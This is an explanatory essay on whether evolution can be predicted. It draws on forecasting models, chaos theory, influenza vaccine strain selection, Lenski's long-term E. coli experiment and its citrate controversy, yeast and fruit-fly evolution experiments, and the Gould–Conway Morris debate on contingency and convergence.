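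All of this concerns forms that already exist. A related species, *Timema podura*, separated from *T. cristinae* millions of years ago and also lives on *Adenostoma*, but there it has evolved a grey or brown body instead of a stripe. When researchers released dark and striped *T. cristinae* on that shrub, the striped ones survived better. This suggests that the stripe may be the better camouflage and that *T. podura* never acquired the mutations for it. *T. podura* also lacks at least one large chromosomal rearrangement that is associated with stripes in *T. cristinae*. But the two species live in different habitats, and dark bodies may work better where *T. podura* lives. If the missing mutations are the explanation, even complete knowledge of the birds and the shrubs would not have been enough to predict which species would become striped.

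### Is chance or ignorance the limit?

The finches and stick insects are relevant to a dispute over whether evolution is hard to forecast mainly because of random limits (chance) or data limits (ignorance). Nosil and colleagues accept that both play a part but argue that better data could improve forecasts considerably.

Gompert and colleagues then compared the two limits mathematically. Suppose that a variant has frequency *p* and advantage *s*. Over one generation, drift adds an uncertainty (measured as a variance) of *p*(1 − *p*)/2*N*ₑ to the forecast. *N*ₑ is the effective population size, which is often only about a tenth of the number of animals a census would count. Imperfect knowledge of *s* adds [*p*(1 − *p*)]² × var(*s*), where var(*s*) is the variance of our estimate. Ignorance is therefore the greater problem when:

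**var(s) × p(1 − p) > 1/(2Nₑ)**

One population of stick insects has an estimated effective size of 110. For a variant at 50% in a population of that size, uncertainty about selection adds more error to a forecast than drift does if the standard error of our estimate of *s* is more than about 0.13. Smaller errors matter in larger populations because drift is weaker. With an effective size of 10,000, the threshold is only 0.014.

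Gompert and colleagues also simulated many possible futures for populations loosely based on the two field studies. They measured predictability as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance among the simulated futures. In one version of the stick-insect model, precision was 278 when drift was the only source of variation and 128 when uncertainty about selection was the only source. Doubling the size of the experiment used to measure selection raised precision from 128 to 242, but making it five times as large added little more.

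The contrast was greater in the finch model. Precision was 384 with drift alone, but only 4 to 25 when the simulations included uncertainty about selection, climate or the genes involved. Tripling the number of experiments on how seeds affect selection raised precision from 25 to 188 when nothing else was uncertain, but the benefit was smaller when future weather was also uncertain.

This is good evidence that ignorance of selection often limits short-term forecasts more than drift does. It doesn't show that ignorance matters more than chance in general, because the simulations covered at most 100 generations and left out new mutations. Over longer periods, more depends on which mutations arise, as the stripes of *T. cristinae* suggest. More data also help little when the effective population size is below about 50.

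The dispute also depends partly on what counts as missing data. Gompert and colleagues include the weather because someone could in principle discover its physical causes, but they acknowledge that in practice forecasters can only give probabilities for variables such as temperature. Unpredictable rain is as much of an obstacle to forecasting finch evolution as random mutation is, because measuring more finches would improve our estimate of how a drought affects beaks but wouldn't help us predict when the next drought will come.

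### When the environment evolves too

Droughts occur whether or not finches have adapted to them, but predators, parasites and competitors can evolve in response to a species' adaptations. Through this process, called coevolution, a successful adaptation can change the selection pressure that produced it. If prey evolve to run faster, for example, slow predators go hungry, and the faster predators that replace them favour even faster prey.

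HIV and the immune system coevolve inside a single patient. *Parallel HIV-1 fitness landscapes shape viral dynamics in humans and macaques* (Shimagaki, Lynch and Barton, 2025) estimates how selection acted on the virus in two people, based on samples taken over time after infection. In the first six months, selection strongly favoured mutations that helped the virus escape antibodies specific to the patient's own strain, or that changed the sugars coating its outer protein. It then favoured, more weakly, mutations that helped the virus escape broadly neutralising antibodies, which work against many strains. A forecast based only on the early pressures would have missed this shift.

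But changing selection pressures can follow a similar course in different hosts. Shimagaki and colleagues also studied 13 macaques infected with a hybrid virus whose outer protein came from the viruses of the same two patients. Their estimates of how mutations affected the virus's fitness were strikingly similar in humans and macaques, even though each animal's immune system responded differently. However, the number of macaques in which a mutation appeared was only weakly related to its effect on fitness, because many mutations with little or no effect also appeared repeatedly.

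A population can even change its own selection pressure without involving another species. If most birds eat small seeds, small seeds may run short, and a bird that prefers large ones will do better. As its descendants multiply, large seeds may run short instead. With a single trait, this feedback often leads to a balance, as it does in the stick insects, but it can have the opposite effect when many traits interact.

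### How chaos arises

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even though the rules that govern it involve no chance. Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, asked how often this would happen to a single species whose members compete with each other. Their model describes how each trait, *x*ᵢ, changes over time:

**dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³**

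The first two terms come from competition. The coefficients *b* and *a* specify how each trait, and each combination of two traits, affects the direction in which trait *i* evolves. The last term keeps the traits within bounds, since the environment supports fewer individuals with extreme traits. The equation has no term for a change in climate or any other outside event.

Ispolatov and Doebeli generated 50 random sets of coefficients for each number of traits they tested. Without interactions between traits, the population always settles at an equilibrium. With interactions, a significant share of the systems were chaotic at about 15 traits, most were at about 35, and almost all were above 75. With many traits, selection kept changing the population, which could eventually visit nearly every combination within its bounds but never settled on a best design.

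Competition can also change the number of competitors. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017) describes a later model of this kind, in which populations split repeatedly into coevolving species when frequency dependence was strong enough. The number of species eventually levelled off, at a value that rose exponentially with the number of traits.

We can work out what chaos would mean for a forecaster. Suppose that an error in measuring the average beak depth of a population doubles every five generations, and that a forecast is useful until it is wrong by 1 mm. If the initial error is 0.1 mm, it must grow tenfold, which takes log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings, or about 17 generations. If we measure the beaks 1,000 times more precisely, the initial error is 0.0001 mm, about a tenth of the width of a typical bacterium. The forecast now lasts about 66 generations.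 In general, measuring *k* times more precisely adds:

**5 × log₂(k) generations**

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely (*k* = 1,000) would extend the forecast by about 50 generations, and measuring a million times more precisely would extend it by only about 100. A thousandfold improvement in the data might transform an ordinary forecast, but in a chaotic system each such improvement adds the same number of generations.

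In a stick-insect population, by contrast, *D* is −0.48. If we overestimate the initial share of striped insects by 10 points, the formula above gives an error of 5.2 points after one generation and 0.4 points after five. The effects of a poor measurement soon disappear, so the forecast error comes mainly from later pushes. Frequency-dependent selection can therefore make forecasts more or less sensitive to errors, depending on its strength and on how many traits are involved.

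It is unclear how much real evolution is chaotic. Ispolatov and Doebeli think that many traits affect competition in most organisms, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for this. They chose their model's coefficients at random, whereas those of living species are the product of a long history. The philosopher Pence points out in *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution* that time in the model does not correspond to years or generations. Chaos might therefore take so long to appear that it hardly affects the forecasts people want to make. Gompert and colleagues say that biologists have not yet established by observation whether chaotic evolution occurs or how common it is.

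Pence argues that evolution is hard to forecast whether or not the environment changes. If the environment stays constant for long enough, chaos may set in, and if it changes sooner, forecasts based on present fitness will fail. This is too pessimistic about environments that change in regular ways. Chevin and colleagues note that Rego-Costa, Débarre and Chevin found in 2018 that a cycling environment can alter how predictable evolution is when frequency dependence is complex enough to cause chaos, so environmental change and frequency dependence have to be studied together.

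Some kinds of prediction are also still possible when evolution is chaotic. When Ispolatov and Doebeli simulated large numbers of traits, a trait's values over a long period always had much the same distribution, whichever coefficients they had drawn. One could therefore predict how often a trait would fall within a certain range without knowing its value at any particular time. Errors also grow only in some combinations of traits, so a forecast of a single trait may stay accurate for much longer than the rate at which errors double suggests.

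### Questions that a perfect model might not answer

Even if we overcame all these obstacles and had a model that calculated each generation exactly from the one before, some questions about evolution might still be unanswerable, as Day (2011) proved in *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*.

His example is whether the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic will ever cause another. If it will, we will see it happen if we run the model long enough. But if a million simulated years pass without another pandemic, we still won't know whether it will never happen or just hasn't happened yet.

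If only a limited number of outcomes were possible, the model would eventually repeat itself, and we could stop running it. But the smallest of influenza's eight gene segments is about 800 letters long, so that segment alone has 4⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences. Day therefore treats the possibilities as infinite. He considers open-ended evolution, which in the simplest version of the proof means that a population never returns to an earlier state.

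In one kind of evolution, which Day calls progressive, we could always find out whether a population will ever reach a given state. All the possible states can be numbered in advance, using a rule that a computer could follow, so that the number rises with every generation. To find out whether state 5,000 will ever appear, we run the model until the number passes 5,000. If the state hasn't appeared by then, it never will.

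Day also proved the converse, that if we can always tell whether a state will occur, then a suitable numbering must exist. We can give the state that the population reaches at step *i* the number 2*i* and use the odd numbers for states that it never reaches, so the numbers rise with every step. A theory that can answer every question of this form is therefore possible if and only if evolution is progressive in Day's technical sense. The rising number need not correspond to complexity, fitness or anything else a biologist would recognise as progress.

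The theorem restricts only predictions with no time limit, so it does not show that evolution is unpredictable. Day assumes that we can predict each step, and with such a model we could always find out whether the 1918 strain will return within 50 years by simulating those 50 years. Some questions with no time limit may be answerable too. The theorem also concerns only deductions from a model, so it doesn't affect our confidence that bacteria will evolve resistance to a new antibiotic if we base that confidence on having seen it happen many times. Day also leaves open whether real evolution is progressive. In practice, most forecasts will fail long before his limit matters, because we don't know enough about selection or future environments.

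### Forecasting influenza

Influenza forecasting combines many of these problems, and people have to act on the forecasts. Flu vaccines take months to manufacture, so the World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern hemisphere's winter vaccine in the preceding February, and the virus keeps changing in the meantime. A strain that infects many people leaves them partly immune to it and to similar strains, which gives an advantage to viruses that look different to the immune system. The virus is thus under frequency-dependent selection, but past frequencies matter as well as current ones, because people may keep some immunity to strains that have disappeared.

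In 2014 the physicists Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a method for predicting which branches of H3N2, one of the main types of seasonal influenza, would grow over the following year. They estimated each strain's fitness from the genetic sequence of haemagglutinin, the surface protein that is the main target of antibodies. Changes in the parts that antibodies recognise raise fitness if they make the strain unlike those to which people are already immune. Changes elsewhere tend to lower fitness, because they are more likely to damage a working protein.

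The method then projects the present mix of strains forward. Each strain's expected share next year is proportional to:

**present share × e^fitness**

Suppose one branch makes up 80% of the viruses and another 20%, and the smaller branch's fitness is higher by 2. Over the next year, its share is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, relative to the larger branch's. This changes the ratio between them from 20:80 to about 148:80, so the smaller branch should make up about 65% of the viruses next year. A forecaster who chose the branch that is most common now would pick the wrong one.

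This approach avoids some of the difficulties described above. It starts with variants that are already circulating, so no one has to guess which mutations will arise. It also recalculates the selection pressure as immunity builds up, instead of assuming that last year's most successful variants will keep spreading. In later tests on the years 2004 to 2016, Łuksza and Lässig found that it predicted the fate of branches better than a model without selection, for up to about a year ahead. Some of those years had already passed when they built the model, which makes those years a weaker test than seasons that were still to come.

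A one-year forecast is only just long enough for choosing a flu vaccine strain, because a strain recommended in February has to match the viruses that people will catch between about October and the following spring, 8 to 14 months later. In that time, a branch that is rare or does not yet exist can become common, as happened in the 2025–26 season. An H3N2 branch called subclade K spread widely after the northern hemisphere's vaccine strain had been chosen in February 2025. It had several changes in haemagglutinin that the vaccine strain lacked, and antibodies raised against the vaccine strain recognised it less well. If vaccines could be made faster, the strain could be chosen later, and the forecast would be shorter and easier even with the same forecasting methods.

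## Do repeated evolution experiments end the same way?

Each influenza season happens only once, so nobody can find out how else it might have gone. With bacteria in flasks, biologists can start many identical populations, keep them under the same conditions, and compare the results. Because bacteria survive freezing, researchers can also store samples along the way and later thaw one to restart evolution from that point. They can also thaw the ancestor and grow it alongside its descendants to see which multiply faster. The biologist Richard Lenski, who started the longest experiment of this kind, calls this "time travel" in *From Here to Eternity*.

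### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* in 1988 from a single strain. Every day, his team moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold and then run out of glucose, their food. That growth takes log₂(100) = 6.64 generations, and the team freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, or about 75 days. The populations never mix, and they began with almost no genetic variation, so nearly all later differences between them come from new mutations.

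All twelve populations became much fitter in this environment, quickly at first and then more slowly. By generation 20,000 they grew roughly 70% faster than the ancestor. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, their fitness curves have been very similar but not identical, which is perhaps unsurprising because fitness combines the effects of all the underlying changes.

Many traits changed in parallel too. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) lists larger cells, faster growth on glucose and a shorter delay before growth resumes each day. All twelve populations also lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, through similar deletions involving the same mobile piece of DNA.

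At least three genes changed in all twelve populations, while most genes changed in none. Chance would rarely produce that pattern, so the shared changes probably reflect selection. But when the same gene changed in several populations, the mutations were usually at different places within it.

The populations also differed in ways that could not be seen from their growth on glucose. After 2,000 generations, fitness varied about a hundred times as much between populations on the sugars maltose and lactose as it did on glucose. In one population, two types of cell have lived together since before generation 6,000. One grows better on glucose, and the other survives better once the glucose has gone, partly by feeding on the remains of the first. Frequency-dependent selection maintains both, as it does the two forms of stick insect.

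### Adaptation, chance and history

When two populations end up different, either they started out different or different things happened to them afterwards. Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, separated these causes by founding several populations from each of several ancestors. With two imaginary founders, the results might look like this:

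| | Fitness at the start | Fitness of three populations at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Founder 1 | 0.80 | 1.37, 1.40, 1.43 |
| Founder 2 | 1.20 | 1.39, 1.42, 1.45 |

Average fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.41 because of adaptation. Populations from the same founder differ by a few hundredths, which must be due to chance because they started with the same genes and evolved in the same environment. The gap between the averages for different founders measures the effect of history. It shrinks from 0.40 to 0.02, which is small enough that chance could explain it.

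Travisano's team took one strain from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each strain and grew all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations. The twelve strains differed widely in fitness on maltose at the start, but adaptation erased most of the effect of history, and their descendants ended up with similar fitness. Cell size, which had little to do with fitness, continued to depend much more on history and chance than fitness did.

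The effects of history may be harder to erase when the founders are less closely related. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment with four wild strains of *E. coli*, each in its original form and in three versions with an added beneficial mutation. The researchers evolved 192 populations for 2,000 generations, with three populations of every version in each of four environments. Both the wild strain and the added mutation affected how much fitness increased, but only the added mutations had a predictable effect. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), a review of such work, likewise concludes that selection is less able to produce the same result as lineages accumulate differences.

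### How one population came to use citrate

Lenski's medium also contains citrate to keep iron available to the bacteria. It has about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present. Around generation 31,000, some cells in one population, Ara−3, began to feed on citrate. After generation 33,000, their descendants took over most of the population, which grew to several times its former size. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that none of the other eleven populations has gained this ability.

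*E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that the citrate users had a duplicated stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. The duplication put one copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present.

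The first cells that could use citrate did so poorly. The new arrangement raised fitness by only 1% when the team built it into a related strain that could not use citrate. Under the 2*s* rule, a mutation with such a small advantage will usually disappear. Later mutations made more copies of the arrangement, which let the cells take up much more citrate.

### Restarting the population

Citrate use might have appeared so late because it required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations in that population. Biologists call the second possibility contingency, meaning that an outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test the two explanations. If the mutation was merely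 rare, bacteria from early and late in the population's history should be equally likely to evolve citrate use. If it depended on earlier mutations, the later bacteria should be more likely to evolve it.

They tested 270 clones, each of them descended from a single cell. In one experiment, they put 72 new populations through the original daily routine, and 4 of these came to use citrate. In two larger experiments, they spread dense cultures on dishes where citrate was the only food and found another 13 citrate users. The 17 came from the following clones:

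| When the clone lived | Clones tested | Clones that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the experiment (the ancestor) | 1 | 0 |
| First 15,000 generations | 60 | 0 |
| Generation 20,000 or later | 209 | 13 |

The team tested about 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and another 9 trillion from the 60 early clones, so too little testing does not explain the early clones' failures.

By generation 20,000, Ara−3 had split into three branches, whose differences are further evidence of contingency. When clones were restarted, 8 of 37 from the branch that eventually produced the citrate users evolved citrate use again, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two branches. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. Blount and colleagues (2012) inferred that at least two earlier mutations had helped citrate use evolve, one before the branches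 separated and another in the successful branch.

To find out how the earlier mutations helped, the team inserted many copies of the new *citT* arrangement into the ancestor and into one clone from each branch. All four strains could then grow on citrate, but only the one from the successful branch grew well, which is an example of epistasis. However, Blount and colleagues could not rule out that an earlier mutation had also made the necessary DNA rearrangements more likely.

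They also examined 19 citrate users that had evolved in restarts. All had mutations affecting *citT*, but of several kinds. Eight were duplications like the original one, though no two had the same boundaries. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted near *citT* and switched it on. Someone who knew about the first case could have predicted which gene would be affected in the restarts, but not which mutation would affect it.

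### Citrate use within weeks

*Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016) reports 46 independent citrate-using strains, nearly all of which evolved within a few weeks. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, the researchers added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth and moved the bacteria to fresh medium once a week instead of once a day, so citrate was almost the only food for most of the week.

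This worked even with the strain from which Lenski had started. When Van Hofwegen's team grew it with the same concentration of citrate as in Lenski's medium, 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks. The fastest strains in the study took only about 12 generations, but counting generations exaggerates the contrast with Lenski's experiment, because the cells spent most of their time starving and not dividing. In calendar time, the fastest strains still took only about three weeks, compared with 15 years in Lenski's experiment.

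The team sequenced four of their strains and found the same kinds of change to *citT* as in Lenski's population. They concluded that citrate use was rare in his experiment as an artefact of the conditions. Each daily transfer discards 99% of the cells and gives the rest fresh glucose, on which slow-growing citrate users compete badly. Lenski's strain also has a genetic defect that makes it harder to recover succinate, a nutrient that *E. coli* releases in exchange for citrate. In an accompanying commentary, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) agreed that intermittent selection could explain the delay, since citrate use is an advantage for only part of each day.

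Lenski and Blount replied that they had inferred contingency from the restarts, not from the length of the delay. In the restarts, early and late clones faced the same conditions, and only late ones produced citrate users. That comparison holds even though the ancestor can evolve citrate use under a different and much stronger selection pressure. This reply seems right to me, but it doesn't refute the critics' explanation of the delay.

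Later research has brought the two accounts closer together. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, a 2023 paper from Lenski's group, connects citrate use to an earlier change in which some cells began to feed on acetate that others released. This change altered their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful. Mutations with large benefits also became rarer as the population adapted, so weak citrate users faced less competition and could persist. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that the innovation depended on the population keeping its potential to evolve until competition subsided.

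The earlier mutations were not needed for the finished trait to work. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, strains with just two mutations, one that activates *citT* and one that helps cells recover succinate, can use citrate fully. Yet Lenski's bacteria apparently could not evolve the trait this way until other mutations had occurred. Those earlier mutations probably mattered mainly because they allowed the first, weak citrate users to survive.

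Part of the dispute comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that it can mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one. Van Hofwegen's team showed that citrate use is not inherently unlikely in *E. coli*, but there is good evidence that it depended on earlier mutations under the conditions of Lenski's experiment. That evidence concerns one trait in one population, so it does not show that evolution in general is contingent. In 1988, a forecaster who understood *citT* might have predicted that bacteria with little to eat except citrate would evolve to use it, but could not have predicted which of Lenski's twelve populations would do so, or when.

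### Predictable gains from unpredictable mutations

With only twelve populations, it is hard to measure how much a population's starting point affects its later evolution. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues used 640 populations of yeast in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (2014). They chose 64 closely related founders that differed in fitness, started ten populations from each, and let them evolve for about 500 generations in the same environment.

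Descendants of less fit founders tended to gain more fitness. Much about a population's improvement could therefore be predicted from its initial fitness, without knowing anything about its genes. But when the team sequenced 104 evolved clones, they found that the founder's genotype was little help in predicting which mutations would follow.

The explanation is a regular form of epistasis. The researchers put the same beneficial mutations into strains of different fitness and found that the mutations consistently helped fitter strains less. For example, a mutation might raise the fitness of a less fit strain by 5% but that of a fitter one by only 2%. Many mutations follow this rule, so it matters less which of them a population acquires. Populations that start out less fit tend to catch up, as Travisano's did on maltose, and all of them improve more slowly as they become fitter, as Lenski's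 have.

Epistasis made the outcome harder to predict in the two-site example, but it made fitness easier to predict in the yeast, because the mutations usually remained helpful in fitter strains. The yeast result covers only 500 generations in one laboratory environment, though, and a forecast based on it would not have shown that a population was about to evolve the ability to use a new food.

### Fruit flies under reversed selection

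Experiments on yeast and bacteria often start with little or no genetic variation, so each population depends on its own new mutations. Populations of sexually reproducing animals usually start with plenty of variation. In the preprint *Beyond Fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied fruit flies already bred for hundreds of generations to reproduce either early, on a 10-day cycle, or late, on a 28-day cycle. The early breeders develop faster, lay more eggs when young and die sooner. The team switched ten populations of each type to the other cycle.

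Both groups evolved towards the type they had been switched to. The death rates of the new early breeders matched those of long-established early breeders by about generation 143, and those of the new late breeders matched those of long-established late breeders by about generation 51. The flies' development times also converged.

Their genomes changed just as consistently. The team tracked the frequencies of variants at about 1.39 million sites. At roughly 600,000 of these, the frequencies changed differently in the two groups, mostly in opposite directions. Flies inherit neighbouring sites together, so selection may have acted on far fewer than 600,000 variants. By the end, the team found no site at which the new early breeders differed significantly from the old early breeders, or the new late breeders from the old late breeders. The test ignored small differences, so the genomes may not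 have been identical, but the agreement is much closer than any found among Lenski's populations.

Surprisingly, the early breeders could change back even though they had lost much of their genetic variation. When the researchers sequenced one early-breeding population more thoroughly, they found that some of the variation that seemed lost was still there. Of 214,247 sites that had seemed to have a single version, at least 24,004 (about 11%) also had a rare one, with an average frequency of 1.6%.

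Drift should have removed many such variants from populations of about a thousand flies. Arnold and colleagues therefore suggest that selection maintains them, because a variant that helps a fly reproduce early may harm it in some other way. The direct evidence of hidden variants comes from only one population, but the rebound in variation occurred in all ten populations that switched to late breeding.

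A variant is much more likely to survive in every population if each one starts with many copies of it. A thousand flies have 2,000 copies of each gene, so a variant with a frequency of 1.6% is present in 32 copies. Suppose the switch to late breeding gives it a 5% advantage. By the 2*s* rule, each copy has about a 10% chance of founding a lasting line, so the chance that all 32 fail is 0.9³², or about 3%. The variant therefore has about a 70% chance of surviving in all ten populations. If each population instead had a single new copy, that chance would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion.

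Sexual reproduction makes the result even more repeatable. In bacteria that don't exchange genes, two useful mutations in different cells compete, and one may eliminate the other, but a fly can inherit both. When a trait depends on many variants, losing a few by chance also has little effect on the total response.

All of these flies descend from the same stock, so the populations started with many of the same variants. Populations from unrelated stocks might have reached the same death rates through different genes. Existing variation also doesn't help when the solution requires a variant that no founder has, such as the rearranged *citT* gene.

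### What repeated at each level

In the microbes, fitness was more repeatable than which genes changed, and the exact mutations were the least repeatable. The flies were an exception at the genetic level because they reused variants they already had.

| Experiment | Fitness | Traits | Genes | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations | Similar rise in all twelve, with small lasting differences | Larger cells and loss of ribose use in all; citrate use in one | At least three genes changed in all twelve | Usually different, even within the same gene |
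| Restarts of the citrate population | Not the outcome under test | Citrate use from 13 of 209 later clones and none of 61 earlier ones | *citT* affected in all 19 citrate users examined | Several kinds |
| Yeast from 64 founders | Gains largely predictable from the founder's fitness | Not the outcome under test | Founder's genotype a poor guide | Largely unpredictable |
| Fruit flies under reversed selection | Not measured as a single quantity | Death rates and development time converged | Many of the same regions changed | Existing variants reached similar frequencies |

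## Does the history of life show that the main outcomes were bound to appear?

The experiments described above last decades at most and start from ancestors that researchers chose. Eyes, skeletons and human minds took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the history that produced them has happened only once. To find out whether it could have gone differently, biologists look for parts of that history that nearly repeat each other.

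### Gould and Conway Morris

The Burgess Shale in British Columbia preserves sea animals that lived about 508 million years ago. Some of them resemble nothing alive today, such as *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a claw-tipped hose on the front of its head. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould argued that the groups that soon died out were no worse adapted than those that survived, so survival was a matter of luck. *Pikaia*, one of the survivors, may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. If it had died out too, there might be no fish, birds or humans.

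Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" to a time before these extinctions and replaying it. He expected any replay to lead "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken." According to *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*, he saw contingency as a middle way between determinism and complete randomness. We may be able to explain afterwards why some groups did well, but nobody studying the Burgess animals at the time could have predicted which groups would.

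In 1985 the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, considered a similar idea. He wrote that if the early spread of animals ran again, the successful body plans "may have included wiwaxids rather than mollusks". Wiwaxids were a scaly group that died out. He later became Gould's best-known opponent. According to the London Review of Books' *Improbable Destinies*, he insisted in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) that evolution's options are tightly constrained. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the sea.

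Conway Morris's main evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. There are a limited number of ways to survive on Earth, and only a few designs work for each. For example, ichthyosaurs, dolphins and many fish all evolved streamlined bodies, which reduce drag in water. If he is right, it matters little whether *Pikaia* survived, since some other lineage would eventually have filled the same roles.

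Gould and Conway Morris disagree less than they appear to, because Gould was arguing that chance determines which lineages survive, while Conway Morris was arguing about which designs appear. If the history of life were replayed, there might be no vertebrates but still be fast, streamlined predators. Whether the main outcomes were bound to appear therefore depends partly on whether "outcomes" means lineages or designs.

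### Two meanings of contingency

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two claims in Gould's writing. One is that evolution can produce different outcomes from the same starting point, even in identical environments, which makes the outcome unpredictable. The other is that outcomes depend on what came before, so different starting points lead to different outcomes.

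Gould thought that the results of evolution carry traces of where they started, unlike a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which comes to rest in the same place wherever it started inside the rim. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but selection has not erased the difference in their ancestry, since whales still carry the remains of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

Gould did not always keep the two claims apart. In *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, Beatty points out that Gould sometimes wrote of replaying from an identical start and sometimes of slightly altering an early event. Altering the start shows that small differences can have large effects, but not how the differences arise. Beatty thinks Gould needed the identical version because he argued that *Pikaia*'s survival was itself a matter of luck.

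To test for unpredictability, we need several runs from the same starting point, as in Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*. Such runs almost never occur in nature, so comparisons of wild species mainly test dependence on the past. If lineages with different histories evolve the same trait in similar environments, that counts against both unpredictability and dependence on the past, since the lineages also experienced different chance events. If they evolve different traits, the cause could be their ancestry, chance, or an unnoticed difference between their environments.

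*Anolis* lizards in the Caribbean provide one of the best comparisons. The biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues studied them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the islands, but each island has the same four types, adapted to different parts of trees. The lizards that live on twigs have short legs and well-developed toe pads, and they creep about in search of food. Those that live on trunks and the ground have longer legs and run after their prey. Biologists have chased lizards along rods of different widths and measured their speed and agility. These measurements are direct evidence that the body shapes suit the perches.

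This is strong evidence that the islands' different histories did not prevent the same set of lizards from evolving. But all the lizards belong to one genus and began with similar bodies. The comparison shows what happens when starting points differ a little, while Gould asked what would happen if an entire group such as the vertebrates had never existed. It also does not test his lottery, because that would require many comparable extinctions to see whether the same groups survived.

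### How many times did the eye evolve?

The eye is the most famous example of convergence, and the number of times it evolved depends on what counts as an eye. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* reports at least 49 independent lineages with organs containing clusters of light-sensitive cells. It divides these organs into six types, ranging from simple spots to camera eyes, which focus light through a single lens as ours do. Each type has evolved independently at least five times. An eye with all the details of a vertebrate's, including the wiring of the retina, has evolved only once.

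A looser description of an outcome, like a looser forecast, is easier to satisfy. For example, something that detects light would probably evolve again in almost any replay of evolution with sunlit seas and moving animals, but we could infer little from that about whether anything in that world would look like a fish or an octopus.

A list of convergent traits also leaves out the lineages that faced the same selection pressure but did not evolve the trait. A trait that evolved five times is close to inevitable if six lineages faced the relevant pressure, but rare if 10,000 did. People who compile these lists usually start with a striking resemblance and then look for a feature of the environment that explains it. White fur and feathers in snowy places look like obvious camouflage, yet the snow flea, a tiny animal that lives on the surface of snow, is dark. Perhaps it needs to absorb heat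 and has few predators, but this explanation came only after its color was known.

Australia's marsupials have 13 ecological counterparts among the placental mammals of other continents, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel. But kangaroos, which graze as antelope do elsewhere, look nothing like them. To judge how predictable mammal evolution is, we would have to count mismatches like this one too.

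### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, compared 55 innovations that had evolved repeatedly with 23 that biologists had thought unique. The repeated ones include multicellular bodies, ears and the injection of venom. The apparently unique ones, according to Live Science, include the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language.

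Most of the 23 are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated innovations are much younger. Vermeij argued that we should expect this if evidence of repeats disappears over time. An innovation might evolve in several lineages, all but one of which later die out. As support, he looked at groups that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, such as the shell-lip tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75% had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out.

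*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes an event that happened twice, though biologists long treated it as unique. The ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired the same ability from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

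Vermeij concluded that most innovations would reappear in a replay. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* lists photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even human language among those he expected, though at different times and in somewhat different forms. His evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It shows that an innovation can look unique when it isn't, but not how many of the 23 only look unique. And human language is so recent that hundreds of millions of years of lost evidence can't explain why we know of only one case.

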